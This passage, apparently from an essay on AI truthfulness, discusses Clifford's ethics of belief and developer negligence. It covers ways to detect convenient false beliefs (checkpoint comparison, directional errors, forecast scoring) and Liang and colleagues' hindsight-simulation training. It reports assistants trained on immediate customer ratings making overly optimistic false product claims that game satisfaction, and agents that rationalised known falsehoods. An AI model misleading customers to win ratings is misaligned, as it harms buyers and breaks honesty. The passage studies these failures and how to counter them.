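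### Blame for a convenient belief

The philosopher William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a human case in which a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He suspects that he ought to pay for an overhaul, but he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, and puts aside his suspicions about the people who built and repaired it. By the time it sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance.

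Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The man's belief was sincere, but he had no right to it on his evidence, because he had reached it by stifling his doubts. Clifford added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Sincere belief cleared the directors in *Derry v Peek* of fraud, but in Clifford's view it doesn't remove moral blame.

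The agents in *Trilemma* resemble the shipowner fairly closely, because they acknowledged the falsehood in their reasoning and then argued it away. An assistant whose belief shifted in training may never have had any doubts to suppress. Its developer is more like the shipowner, because it chose to train on ratings from customers who couldn't check the claims, earns money from the sales, and may prefer not to ask why so many phones are returned.

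*Truthful AI* compares a complex AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other staff know is false. We might say that the company lied even though the spokesperson did not. If nobody at the developer knows that the assistant is wrong, there is no lie of this kind, but there may still be negligence. *Truthful AI* proposes a standard under which developers, or the people who instruct a system, could be responsible for falsehoods that the system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. Under this standard, we would reach much the same verdict as Clifford without having to reconstruct how the belief arose.

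### What could still reveal a shift

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They can ask each checkpoint the same questions to see when an answer changed. Suppose a checkpoint saved before preference training bets as if an unlisted phone had a 30% chance of having 5G, and a later one bets as if the chance were 60%. If the model received no new information about phones in between, preference training probably changed its belief.

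Liang and colleagues tracked something similar for behaviour in their simulated marketplace. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of their purchases fell, eventually below zero. If the assistant's beliefs had changed along with its claims, a lie test at every checkpoint would have found no lies, but comparing checkpoints would have shown the change.

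People outside a company rarely have the earlier versions of a model needed to compare its answers before and after preference training. Even with those versions, the comparison can mislead, since a version trained only to predict text may answer a question badly for reasons unrelated to belief, and a later version may have changed its answer because it learned something true. The comparison also can't reveal a convenient belief that the model had before preference training, perhaps from advertisements in its training data.

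Errors that mostly run in one direction are another kind of evidence of bias. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* cites a survey in which 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field. If the sample was representative, at least 44% of them overrated themselves. The bias shows in their combined answers, even though every one of them could have passed a lie test.

The same reasoning works for an assistant. Suppose it judges whether each of 200 unlisted features is present, half of them are, and it makes 40 mistakes. If it were merely careless, we would expect about 20 of the mistakes to be features it wrongly thinks are present. Chance would produce 30 or more such mistakes only about one time in 900, so it would be a poor explanation for that result.

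This calculation depends on half the features being present. If 80% were present, an assistant that sensibly guessed "present" every time would make all its errors in the convenient direction. It might also have a habit of saying yes. Researchers can separate that habit from a lean towards good news by including features that customers hope a phone lacks, such as preinstalled advertising. A lean towards what customers reward would still not show that the rewards caused it. The evidence would be stronger if two copies trained on opposite preferences made errors that leaned in opposite directions, much as the debaters' beliefs followed the side they drew.

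A lean also doesn't show sincerity, because a liar's false claims lean the same way. Forecasts can help distinguish sincere errors from lies if the assistant has a reason to make them accurate. Suppose it gives each of 100 unlisted features an 80% chance of being present, and 55 turn out to be. Under the quadratic rule that set the debaters' prizes, its average penalty is 0.31. Forecasting 55% each time would have reduced the penalty to about 0.25, and the difference, 0.0625, is the square of its 25-point overconfidence. An assistant that knew the true rate and wanted a good score would have forecast 55%.

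Scoring an assistant's forecasts may not reveal a lie, because the assistant might not aim for a good score. If it repeated the lie in its forecasts, it would score as badly as an assistant that believed the claim. Scoring also requires many similar claims with known outcomes. Checking whether a phone has 5G takes a minute, but finding out whether it will last for years takes years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the assistant. There may never be an outcome that settles whether the phone was the best choice for that customer.

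### Feedback after the outcome is known

All these checks are meant to detect a false belief after training has produced it. Liang and colleagues tried to remove the cause by changing when customers give their ratings. A customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise the rating by making that prediction too optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the purchase and its outcome before the simulated customer gives a rating. The assistant's statements can still influence which phone the customer buys, but they can't change whether that phone has 5G.

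Liang and colleagues tested the resulting assistants on people recruited online, who had to buy products with particular features. Participants rated the conversation, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the conversation again. The researchers also scored the real value of each purchase. A product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable product.

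| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two assistants' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the one trained with hindsight. Its first ratings correlated with the real value of the purchase, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. It raised Llama-3-8b's score on the general benchmark for made-up answers to 0.50, whereas training on immediate ratings had barely changed it.

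Hindsight should work against sincere errors as well as lies. A false claim about 5G disappoints the customer whether or not the assistant believed it, so the reward no longer favours the belief. This has the same effect as a judge who checks claims against the facts. In the illustrative model of rewarded speakers, such a judge lowered belief. But Liang and colleagues measured claims, purchases and ratings, so their results don't show that beliefs became more accurate.

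The simulation itself could preserve a false belief. If the simulator and the assistant both assume that unlisted phones have 5G, the simulated customer will go home satisfied and the training will reinforce the mistake. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcomes don't give the assistant a reason to mislead, because those errors don't depend on what it says. That is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Developers can avoid this problem by using real outcomes, such as returned phones, though they would have to wait for them.

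Feedback based on real outcomes is also incomplete. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information. A customer who decides against a phone because the assistant wrongly said it lacked 5G may also never discover the mistake, so feedback from buyers alone could teach an assistant to be too pessimistic. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gives the simulated customer all the information about the products, which would expose this error, but real customers seldom learn that much about the phones they didn't buy.
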